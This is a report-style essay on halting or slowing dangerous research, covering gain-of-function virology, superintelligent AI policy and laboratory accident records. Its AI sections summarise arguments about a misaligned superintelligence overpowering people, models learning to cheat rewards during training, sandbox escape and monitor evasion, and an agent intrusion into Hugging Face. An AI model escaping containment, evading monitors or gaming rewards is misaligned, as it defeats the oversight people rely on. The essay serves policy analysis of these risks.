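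Wain-Hobson (2014), in *An Avian H7N1 Gain-of-Function Experiment of Great Concern*, discussed an ostrich virus that researchers had made airborne in ferrets without weakening it. If the result carried over to humans, he wrote, the fatality rate among those infected would be about 30 times that of the 1918 flu. That is a big assumption, because ferrets are only a stand-in for humans. He also warned that a milder virus that spreads well can do more harm overall than a deadlier one that spreads poorly, so making a virus less deadly does not make an experiment safe.

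Lipsitch wants to stop a narrower range of work than some campaigners do. He would end work to create new flu strains that are both transmissible and virulent, and spend the money on other research and on surveillance. He wrote that existing methods had never identified a flu strain as risky before it caused a pandemic. But he thought that experiments adapting the SARS and MERS coronaviruses to laboratory animals "might be different", and wanted an independent, quantitative analysis before they continued.

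Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, says in WBHM's *Trump restricts funding for ‘gain-of-function’ research* that either an accident or a deliberate release could cause a pandemic. Kristin Matthews, a science policy researcher at Rice University, objects in the same report that a ban would leave scientists without the data to find treatments quickly when "another COVID virus comes through". To argue against a proposal as narrow as Lipsitch's, she would need to show that making new pandemic flu strains gives scientists useful data they cannot get from natural viruses. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) says that scientists are divided over the benefits and that the risks are difficult to calculate, so neither side can claim to have settled which is greater.

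The US government has accepted that research must be stopped in the worst cases. Its 2026 policy, as quoted in Infection Control Today (2026), says that some research should not take place "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the policy and dismissed the American Society for Microbiology's complaint about broad definitions, pointing out that a 2004 report by the US National Academies had already listed seven similar categories of experiment. This does not answer the complaint, because the 2004 report listed experiments that should receive expert review. A category suitable for choosing what to review can be much too broad for choosing what to ban.

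### Superintelligent AI: a product nobody can make safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at almost every mental task.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies build AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims into it, and good behaviour in training does not reveal what the model will pursue in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built this way to have aims that leave no room for people and to be able to overpower anyone who resists. Developers usually learn from failures, but they could not learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

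Critics can dispute each step. Good behaviour in training may carry over better than Yudkowsky and Soares predict, and abilities may grow slowly enough for developers to notice and correct bad aims. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so these predictions can't be tested directly, and they are far more certain than the evidence allows. But their policy can be defended without that certainty, because many people would refuse a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, or even 1 per cent, if waiting might reduce it.

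The AI and biological arguments differ on the benefits of the research. Wain-Hobson wants to stop experiments because he thinks they offer almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a safe superintelligence could bring great benefits, but they write in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page that accompanies the book, that nobody can use those benefits "if it just kills everyone".

The two arguments would have to be answered differently. Wain-Hobson's case would be weaker if even one vaccine had depended on a dangerous flu experiment, or if containment became much better. More evidence that AI is useful would not weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's case. They would need to see a reliable way of giving a superintelligence safe aims. Their halt could therefore end, at least in principle, once such a method existed, whereas a ban on experiments with little benefit could be permanent.

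Better containment would be a weaker answer in AI research than in biology, because a superintelligence would, by definition, be better than its builders at finding weaknesses in the barriers around it.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe their ban as narrow. People could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and some medical AI could continue under oversight. Governments would prevent anyone from using AI chips to develop more capable general systems, and the range of permitted uses would depend on how well inspectors could distinguish them from forbidden ones. The ban would be narrow for most users, but it would end the main work of the leading AI companies, so they would resist it much harder than the few laboratories that work on pandemic flu would resist a ban on their research.

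### Technologies that societies have held back

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity is good at impeding technology. They cite uranium enrichment, new drugs, housing and hairdressing, which requires a licence in every US state, though they think governments regulate most of these too much. But licensing is weak evidence that research can be halted. It allows hairdressing to continue, and drug regulators delay products without trying to prevent anyone from discovering them.

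Cases in which a technology stopped, or almost stopped, are more relevant. Supporters of restraint commonly offer the four in the table.

| Technology | What societies restrained | How long | Commercial or military demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | The birth of a cloned child; many countries forbid it, and there is no confirmed case | Since 1997, when scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly | Weak |
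| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | Most outdoor experiments, mainly through public and scientific opposition | Since about 2010, with some exceptions | Weak so far |
| Nuclear power in the United States | New reactors: none that builders began after 1978 entered service until 2023 | 45 years | Strong at first, but with substitutes |
| Biological weapons | Open state programmes | Since the US renunciation of 1969 and the treaty of 1972 | Some military demand |

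Human cloning is the clearest case of successful restraint, but it is the least useful guide to AI because few people were trying to do it when governments banned it. Cloning offers an army or a large company almost nothing, and in animals many attempts end in miscarriage or early death. Parents who want a child also have other options.

Geoengineering is a better test of whether research can be restrained before a race begins, because demand for it might grow much stronger if warming became severe. Harvard researchers planned to release a small amount of particles from a balloon, called off a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after the Sámi people and environmental groups objected, and ended the project in 2024. The restraint has already started to weaken. An American start-up has released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide since 2022, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small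 outdoor trials.

Nuclear power is the best example of a technology being restrained despite commercial demand. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. This happened without anyone deciding to halt the industry, because stricter regulation raised costs, electricity demand grew more slowly than planners expected, and power companies could burn coal or gas instead. A company or an army that wants a more capable AI has no comparable substitute.

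Although other countries kept building reactors, American restraint on nuclear power may still have slowed new ideas everywhere. An experimental molten salt reactor in China follows a design that Americans ran at Oak Ridge from 1965 to 1969, which is some evidence against the view that research simply moves elsewhere when a leading country makes it difficult. But an industry can also stagnate because its product is expensive, whoever regulates it.

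Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend the nuclear precedent, regret that regulation "essentially destroyed" the American nuclear industry. The case shows that societies can hold back a valuable technology, but not that they will choose the right technologies to hold back.

Biological weapons are the closest of the four to a military race, and the record is mixed. Joy called their abandonment a "shining example", and no country openly has a programme today. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme for almost two decades. The United States was able to stop partly because its nuclear weapons meant that a rival's cheating would not leave it defenceless. A country that gave up advanced AI might not have that reassurance.

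Supporters' examples are also skewed, because they look for technologies that stayed undeveloped and leave out those that people tried and failed to stop. A fair list would include cryptography, which American controls delayed before they eventually collapsed. The cases are good evidence that societies can restrain work for decades when few powerful groups want it. Where demand was strong, restraint reduced or delayed the work but did not end it everywhere. This is encouraging for restraining pandemic flu experiments, which have little commercial value, but it is much better evidence that AI can be delayed than that a worldwide ban would last.

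### Past predictions of catastrophe

People have often predicted disasters that did not happen, and some of the forecasts in Joy's essay are doubtful too. He thought it quite likely that engineers would develop molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, within twenty years, but they have not. He also cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 per cent, but he gave no date for it, so it cannot be proved wrong.

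Robin Hanson raises a related doubt about Bostrom's hypothesis in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias. He writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that very unlikely but extreme scenarios lead to bad policy. His request for data is reasonable for dangers that grow gradually, but less helpful for a sudden discovery, since a chart of deaths from explosives up to 1944 would not have shown that an atomic bomb was coming.

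Defenders of a halt reply that survivors will see a record without extinctions however high the risk was. Imagine many worlds in which the chance of extinction is 1 per cent per century, and many others in which it is 50 per cent. After three centuries, about 97 per cent of the safer worlds and 12.5 per cent of the dangerous ones still have people in them, and all of those people see the same record. Bostrom similarly says that humanity has avoided a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, because "we have just been lucky", not because of care or wisdom.

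Philosophers disagree about the reply's premise that people should not treat their own survival as evidence that they live in one of the safer worlds. Even if the premise is correct, the reply only removes a reason to think the risk is low, without giving any reason to think it is high.

The survivor argument also works only for disasters that leave nobody to keep records. If a laboratory virus killed 15 per cent of humanity, the other 85 per cent would know about it, so the absence of such an event is evidence about laboratories. The record of smaller disasters is less reassuring. Wain-Hobson points to the flu pandemic of 1977, which may have come from an inadequately weakened vaccine strain, and to the unresolved origin of COVID-19. The argument helps Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear extinction, much more than critics of pathogen research, who can rely on the accident record instead.

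## The case for continuing under containment, outside oversight and a slower pace

Many scientists, biosafety specialists and AI executives think most research should continue under good precautions and outside scrutiny. They accept that barriers sometimes fail, but think these measures can make the remaining risk small enough to accept. Leaders of the US National Institutes of Health have called the ambitions of pandemic preparedness "utopian". In a rebuttal with Rasmussen, the physician Jeremy Faust answers that the risks are real, but that it is wrong to think scientists cannot overcome them.

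People who hold this middle position disagree about who should set the conditions, whether the conditions should be legally binding, and what should happen to work that cannot meet them.

### Precautions matched to the experiment

Biosafety rules have traditionally set the level of containment by the pathogen's hazard category, whatever the laboratory does with the pathogen. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* calls this a "one-size-fits-all" approach and recommends a risk-based one, which also considers the activity, the people doing it and the local conditions.

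Under that approach, a hospital laboratory that tests patients' samples may need fewer precautions than a research laboratory that infects animals with the same virus. Local conditions also matter, because an escape adds little risk where a disease is already common. Anthrax bacteria are found in animal carcasses in some countries and hardly ever in others, so the same precautions may not suit both. A newly made pandemic pathogen needs the strictest precautions everywhere, since no population has been exposed to it before.

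The risk-based approach would relax some rules and tighten others. Chatham House reports that many current practices have no evidence behind them or are out of proportion to the risk. Work outside the laboratory, such as collecting and transporting samples from wild animals, is largely ungoverned, and Chatham House also wants countries to discuss how to oversee it.

Judging each experiment takes more skill than looking up an organism on a list, and Chatham House describes a severe shortage of people with that skill. Inspectors can also check whether a fixed rule was followed more easily than whether a judgement was sound. The institution that wants to do the experiment usually makes the first judgement, and it has a reason to find the risk acceptable.

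### Who should set the rules

The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) thinks her field already has serious outside oversight and that AI does not. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* retells the year's incidents at AI companies as virus leaks. "Lab 1" leaks a virus that infects a competing laboratory, announces a breakthrough in making viruses more dangerous, and then infects the government of Australia. An imagined member of the public asks for outside regulation with growing alarm, but none arrives. In reality, she writes, virologists must follow institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules.

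She is right about how much permission each field needs. An American laboratory must register with the government before possessing Ebola virus, while an American company can train an AI model without anyone's permission. AI does face some regulation, though. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic backed bills in California, New York and Illinois that require companies to be more open about their models, and Amodei has since argued that openness is no longer enough.

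The national biosafety manual is only advisory and the select agent list has gaps, so Rasmussen goes too far when she adds that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. People can also want stronger rules without believing that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In Senate testimony, the biosecurity researcher Gregory Koblentz (2024) judged a natural origin most likely, but called the inability to rule out a laboratory origin "disturbing" and a sign of significant weaknesses in how the world manages such risks.

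In *Why the Pandemic Probably Started in a Lab*, the molecular biologist Alina Chan (2024) argued that the world should stop bearing the "intolerable risks" of research that could cause pandemics. In the New York Times in August 2026, she called for a binding standard set by a body independent of both researchers and funders.

An overseer's independence from funders may matter as much as its independence from researchers, which is the more familiar demand. An agency that chose to pay for an experiment would be embarrassed by an accident in it, yet the new US policy still relies on funding agencies to receive reports of unexpected results. Congress separated similar roles in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to a new agency. An independent body could also cover privately funded laboratories, but it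 would need staff who understand the experiments, and most people who do are researchers.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own AI standards body by early 2027, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the AI commentator TheZvi. The body may write good technical standards, but it would not be independent in Chan's sense, because AI developers would have set it up.

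Some biosecurity specialists want binding rules for a small part of AI. In 2024 Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity*, pointed out that society does not rely on voluntary promises to ensure that laboratories handle live Ebola virus safely. They proposed that a government agency evaluate certain AI models before release and impose safety measures if necessary, whoever paid for the model. The rule would at first cover only two kinds:

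- models trained with very large amounts of both computation (for example, more than 10²⁶ operations) and biological data
- models trained with less computation on especially sensitive data, such as data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread

Officials would start from a presumption of openness, and could test for dangerous skills on harmless organisms.

### Safety cases

In aviation and nuclear power, a company may have to write a safety case before it can operate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The requirement puts the burden of proof on the company, so missing evidence counts against going ahead.

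OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued for a similar approach in AI. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A model can learn to cheat during this stage if cheating earns the reward.

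OpenAI's guidelines cover the model's behaviour, the barriers around it and how it is monitored, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding cheating, attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. A live monitor should alert a staff member and automatically pause a run before it does harm.

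A safety case has to show how these protections work together, because a list of them does not show how often they would fail at the same time. Suppose that one escape attempt in 100 gets through the sandbox and that the monitor misses one attempt in 20. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 2,000 gets out unnoticed. But if the skills that defeat the sandbox also help a model hide from the monitor, the figure could be as high as one in 100.

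The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of a model by staff or customers. OpenAI also admitted that full safety cases were still a goal, because AI systems behave in complex new ways at each level of ability. By November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. TheZvi doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought companies that followed them fully would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

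A strict requirement for safety cases becomes a halt if nobody can write a convincing one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no one knows how to give a superintelligence safe aims, an honest regulator would refuse to approve training one. Much then depends on how strong an argument the regulator requires.

### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow the improvement of AI models without stopping it, partly because AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did little damage, but he also fears what more capable agents with the same tendencies could do.

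He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because agreements of this kind between companies can be legally difficult.
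3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Without the first step, nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to the second. Amodei would combine the third with continued limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on speed meant to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI offers great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed companies could do so safely.

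The first of those reasons would no longer apply if every country stopped together. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi asks Amodei whether he would then want a pause. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't be. These are fair questions, because the promise to stop means little unless someone specifies what evidence would trigger a stop.

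On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved.

### Protective work first

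Slowing everything equally may achieve nothing. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in twelve, leaving people exposed for two years. Delaying both by three years would still leave them exposed for two years, whereas delaying only the dangerous technology by three years would let the defence arrive a year before it. Bostrom calls changing the order in this way differential technological development.

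Screening DNA orders is a biological example. AI models trained on genetic data may one day help someone design a pathogen, but that person would still need physical DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences, and governments could require this before the models become that capable. Bloomfield and colleagues support such a law and noted in 2024 that no country had one. They do not think it would be enough, because chemists can make short pieces of DNA by routine methods and join them into a whole viral genome.

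A safeguard inside a published model may be even easier to get round. The developers of Evo, an AI model of genomes, trained it without data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants, animals and people. Within weeks of its publication, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a harmless family, but the same method could work with dangerous ones.

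The AI example comes from computer security, where OpenAI describes Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited time in which advanced AI can help people strengthen critical systems before powerful tools for attack become widespread. A developer could let the people who maintain banking or hospital software use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get access to it.

This approach is harder to apply when people disagree about which work is protective. Better ventilation plainly protects against airborne disease, but Lipkin and Fischhoff argue that dangerous gain-of-function research is protective too, and anyone who accepts their argument would want that research to go faster.

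### Learning by using and learning by waiting

The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model the case for slowing mathematically in *Technology Speed Limits*. Their model has one company, one regulator and a technology that is either good or bad, though nobody knows which. In each period, the company chooses how far to develop or deploy the technology. This level can never fall, because society cannot undo the use of a technology.

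Society's payoff *v* is zero at level zero, rises with the level if the technology is good, and falls if it is bad. The company's payoff is *g*(*v*), where *g* rises and never gets less steep. The company may therefore get an outsized share of the gains or bear less than its share of the harm, so it is at least as willing to take risks as society is.

People can learn about the technology by raising the level or by waiting at the same level. Raising it shows what the technology does at a larger scale, but the step can't be reversed. Waiting may also reveal something, such as a side effect that takes years to appear, but it delays any benefits.

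Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator can do well with an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would go if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows, and makes that the maximum, which it updates as new information arrives. The company may know more than the regulator, but this does no harm, because a company that likes risk will go slower than the limit only if it has a good reason to be careful, and society gains from that caution.

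No other policy does better than the speed limit in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would not later want to replace. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change can influence how they change.

A simplified example shows when slowing a technology is better than stopping it. Suppose there are two periods and an even chance that the technology is good. Full use brings a benefit of 10 in each period if the technology is good and a harm of 20 if it is bad. Limited use brings a benefit of 1 if it is good and a harm of 2 if it is bad. After the first period, the regulator may know whether the technology is good and, if it is, can allow full use in the second.

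| Situation | Full use at once | Limited use first | No use first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals the danger | −10 | 3.5 | 0 | Go slowly |
| Waiting reveals it just as well | −10 | 3.5 | 5 | Pause, then decide |
| Only use reveals it, and limited use of a bad technology costs 10 per period | −10 | −4.5 | 0 | Stop |

In the first row, limited use ends with a gain of 11 if the technology is good (1 and then 10) and a loss of 4 if it is bad, because the regulator cannot reverse the first step. The average is 3.5. Slowing is therefore better than stopping when people can learn only by using the technology and the early steps do little harm even if they go wrong. If people can learn as much by waiting, a temporary pause is better. If a single small step could be disastrous, as with the release of a pandemic virus, people should not take it just to learn. All three choices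 fit Koh and Sanguanmoo's result, since a speed limit can be zero temporarily or permanently.

They also consider harms that people can learn to prevent, for example through vaccines or AI safety research. Waiting then has a second benefit, because what people learn may turn a bad technology into a good one. They assume that learning to prevent the harms is at least as hard once the technology is in large-scale use, which is a further reason to do the protective work early.

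In the model, the company has no rivals and cannot break the limit or move abroad. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be or how to enforce them.

A June 2026 paper argues that the 2023 open letter's call for a pause "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The attack on Hugging Face came the following month, but it did little damage and hardly refutes this argument. A larger problem is that a good outcome doesn't show that a gamble was wise. If going ahead in 2023 had carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the most likely result would still have been that people came through safely.

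Amodei also thinks the 2023 pause made little sense, but his reason is that there was little to study. The models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree. He compares working on their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what can go wrong. In the terms of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, researchers would have learned little by waiting in 2023 and would learn much more by waiting now. It is therefore consistent to reject the 2023 pause and support a slowdown in 2026.

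### Overseers depend on the people they oversee

An overseer can act only on what it knows, and much of that comes from the laboratory or company it oversees. Chatham House found that laboratories often record accidents internally without anyone reporting them to national authorities. Workers may keep quiet for fear of reprisals, and governments do not want a reputation for laboratory leaks.

AI companies have similar reasons for secrecy, and they also have trade secrets to protect. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have office space at Anthropic and access to many of its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Anthropic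 and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers.

Written reports are easier to manipulate than evaluators with access. TheZvi doubts that a law could define a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. Outsiders sometimes can't check even basic measurements. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants to base its capability thresholds partly on how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but outsiders cannot verify its published scores, which come from its own internal code.

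Governments can reduce this dependence. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors answer to a public authority and the bank does not choose them. A law could require AI evaluators, or laboratory inspectors, to be appointed in the same way. Regulators can also base the permitted speed of development on what outsiders have confirmed, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. A company then has a reason to share evidence that its system is safe, though it still gains by hiding evidence of danger.

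Overseeing permitted research takes more information than enforcing a ban, because overseers have to find out whether each precaution is effective, not just whether the work is taking place. How far the claim that supervised research is safe can be trusted therefore depends on how much access the overseers have.

### Delay helps only if people use the time

Amodei says the question about any slowdown was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He argues that spending an extra year or two on aligning models with human intentions, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express, he would also use the time for more testing and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

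A speed limit alone does not make researchers use the extra time for safety work. They could spend the extra year preparing a stronger model for when the limit rises, and safety would be as far behind as before. Rules based on conditions avoid part of this problem. Under the thresholds Anews describes, developers would first have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, so a company that wasted the time would not get permission to continue. But someone would have to refuse that permission, and OpenAI left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments should have.

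Biologists already know much of what they would do with more time, such as building better systems for reporting accidents and training more people to assess risks. But Chatham House describes slow progress on risk-based biosafety even where there is no pressing deadline, and notes that laboratories may lack the money for the reporting their own safety plans require. Slowing dangerous research would not fix these problems unless funders paid for the safety work.

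## How often containment laboratories fail, and why

No global rule requires laboratories to report their accidents, so anyone who wants to count them has to search journals, databases and the news. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched PubMed and three collections of accident and outbreak reports for articles in English, Chinese and German. They left out reports that gave too little detail, repeated an earlier report or described an exposure without an infection. Of the 164 reports they found, 94 described infections they could count, for a total of 309 laboratory-acquired infections with 51 pathogens. Eight of the infected people died. The search also found 16 pathogen escapes.

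### Who gets infected, and with what

Most of the 309 infections came from work with common bacteria. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a frequent cause of food poisoning, accounted for 154 of them. Of those, 109 were part of a single outbreak across 38 American states, among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical ones. Some children who lived with a student or worker also became ill.

Governments sort pathogens into four risk groups by hazard. Only three of the infections involved group 4, the most hazardous, while 39 involved group 3 and 251 involved group 2, which includes *Salmonella*. The remaining 16 had no single group. Infections from the lower groups can still be fatal. The bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis*, which causes meningitis, infected seven workers and killed three of them. The plague bacterium killed two people, and Ebola virus, *Salmonella* and the agent of mad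 cow disease killed one each.

Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69.3 per cent of the infections to procedural errors. They count suspected as well as confirmed breaches, and include poor training, the wrong protective equipment and sniffing a culture in its dish. The percentage depends heavily on one pathogen, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, because they put 150 of its 154 infections in this category. Without that pathogen, the share falls to about 41 per cent, but procedural error is still the largest category, ahead of needlestick injuries, spills and unexplained infections.

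### Exposures, infections and escapes

Newspapers often confuse exposures, infections and escapes. An exposure means that someone may have come into contact with a pathogen. An infection means that the pathogen established itself in that person's body, and an escape means that it got past the barriers meant to contain it. Under the American select agent programme, laboratories must report a "release" even if it only exposed a worker inside the building, so a release report doesn't mean that anyone fell ill or that a pathogen reached the public.

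The number of people possibly exposed in a laboratory accident can be much larger than the number infected. After three accidents with the SARS virus, authorities in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing identified 905 people who might have been exposed. Thirteen of them were infected, including 11 in Beijing.

The 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues found are just as varied.

| Kind of incident | Where and when | Known infections |
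|---|---|---|
| Workers caught SARS | Singapore and Taiwan, 2003; Beijing, 2004 | 13 people |
| Staff mishandled live anthrax bacteria | Britain, 2012; two US government laboratories, 2014 and 2015 | None |
| Vaccine plants released a pathogen | Polio: India, 2000–03; Belgium, 2014; Netherlands, 2017. *Brucella*: Lanzhou, China, 2019 | 8 or 10 people in India and 10,528 in Lanzhou; none in the Netherlands; no figure for Belgium |
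| Animals caught a pathogen | Plum Island, US, 2004; Pirbright, Britain, 2007; Tulane, US, 2015 | Farm animals at the first two, two primates at Tulane |
| Other | US: H5N1 flu in a contaminated shipment, 2014; forgotten smallpox vials, 2014; *Brucella*, 2018 | None from the first two; no figure for the third |

In four of the 16 cases, the pathogen never left the immediate laboratory area. In one of these, staff at the National Institutes of Health found old smallpox vials in cold storage during a move. This was an alarming inventory failure, but nothing had leaked. A strict definition of escape excludes these four cases, leaving 12.

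Seventy accidental laboratory leaks have been reported since 1901, the latest in 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. The share of all leaks that infect the public is lower than these figures suggest, because a leak that makes nobody ill usually goes unrecorded. This was particularly true in earlier decades, so the older records contain mostly leaks that did harm. The list for 2000 to 2021 includes mislabelled parcels and forgotten vials, and only five of its 16 incidents have a known human infection.

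The two lists also divide events differently. Four people at the same Beijing institute caught SARS in the laboratory in 2004. These infections appear as four escapes in the longer list and as one in Blacksell and colleagues' list.

### What a count without a denominator can show

Neither list can be used to calculate an accident rate, because neither records how much work was done, for example in laboratory-years. Of the 309 infections, 238 were in the United States and 11 in China, but this doesn't mean that American laboratories are more dangerous. The United States has a great many laboratories, its accidents are more likely to be reported in a journal or newspaper, and it had the large *Salmonella* outbreak.

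The infection counts for risk groups are also easy to misread. They don't show that the strictest laboratories are the safest, because they don't account for how much work was done with each group. There were 251 infections in group 2 and three in group 4, a ratio of about 84 to one. If laboratories did more than 84 times as much work with group 2 pathogens as with group 4 pathogens, an infection was more likely per laboratory-year in group 4. This is quite possible, because many more people handle group 2 pathogens, in hospitals, classrooms and ordinary research.

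A count alone is also poor evidence of a trend. In a 1951 survey, Sulkin and Pike approached about 5,000 American laboratories and learned of 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Blacksell and colleagues found far fewer in two decades of reports worldwide. They think better practice may be part of the reason, but they could count only published cases, whereas Sulkin and Pike asked laboratories directly. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their figures may be the "tip of the iceberg".

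Laboratory infections are especially easy to miss when the disease is also common outside the laboratory. Without a genetic comparison, nobody would know whether a worker who caught COVID-19 during the pandemic was infected at work or on the bus. Severe or dramatic accidents are more likely to be published, so the lists may make a typical accident look worse than it is.

The lists do establish a minimum of twelve escapes past the outer barrier in less than 22 years, or more than one every two years, counting only those that became public. They also show how barriers fail, which can be studied without a denominator, but a few well-studied cases are more useful for this than the totals.

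### Five escapes

**The 1977 flu.** An H1N1 flu virus appeared in north-east China in May 1977 and soon afterwards in the Soviet Union, and spread from there around the world. Human H1N1 flu had disappeared two decades earlier. Flu viruses change constantly as they circulate, but this one was closely related to strains from 1949 and 1950, so it had probably spent the years between in a freezer. Some samples were also sensitive to temperature, a property that researchers select for when weakening a live virus for a vaccine.

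These clues suggest a vaccine programme, perhaps one begun in response to a swine flu outbreak at an American army base in 1976. The virus may have leaked from a plant, or researchers may have given people a vaccine strain that they had not weakened enough. In the second case, the weakening of the virus was the only barrier, so no wall or filter failed. Nobody has identified the institution responsible. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, and Western scientists avoided the subject so they could keep cooperating with them. The laboratory explanation became widely accepted only around 2009.

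A match with an old strain is strong evidence of a laboratory escape, but not proof. In 1995, Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory used to make diagnostic tests, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped from there. Then nearly identical viruses caused outbreaks between 2000 and 2003, far from any laboratory that worked with them. The investigators became less sure, because the virus might be able to persist in nature with hardly any change, though nobody has found out how it would do so.

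In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a secret military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. According to Ken Alibek, a former official of the Soviet weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and the machines then ran for several hours without a replacement. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the security service destroyed most of the hospital records, so the true toll is unknown.

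Officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. Autopsies contradicted this by showing that the victims had inhaled the spores. The location of the cases was also evidence against it, since most of the patients lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant, though animals died much farther away. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later. Since anthrax does not normally pass between people, the outbreak ended without spreading to other cities.

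The three SARS accidents of 2003–04 happened in research institutes after the epidemic had ended. In Singapore, a student working on West Nile virus became infected because his samples were contaminated with SARS virus. Investigators found poor records, faulty equipment and air-filter problems at the BSL-3 laboratory, and concluded that he had too little training. In Taiwan, a scientist at a BSL-4 laboratory found a leaking waste bag while hurrying to leave for a conference. He cleaned up badly and without proper protection, then flew to Singapore. Neither man infected anyone else.

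The Beijing outbreak was worse because the virus had left the high-containment laboratory before anyone was infected. Official accounts suggest that a doctoral student at the National Institute of Virology tried to kill the virus in a sample, failed, and took it to an electron microscopy room. He and another student fell ill in February 2004. A third student, who did not work with SARS, fell ill in March and travelled home by train. Her mother caught the disease while caring for her and died. A nurse also caught it and infected five more people.

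Investigators discovered the outbreak through the nurse, whose illness they traced to the student and then to the institute. Early isolation and quarantine may have stopped it at 11 cases. A disease that spread before people had symptoms would have been much harder to contain this way.

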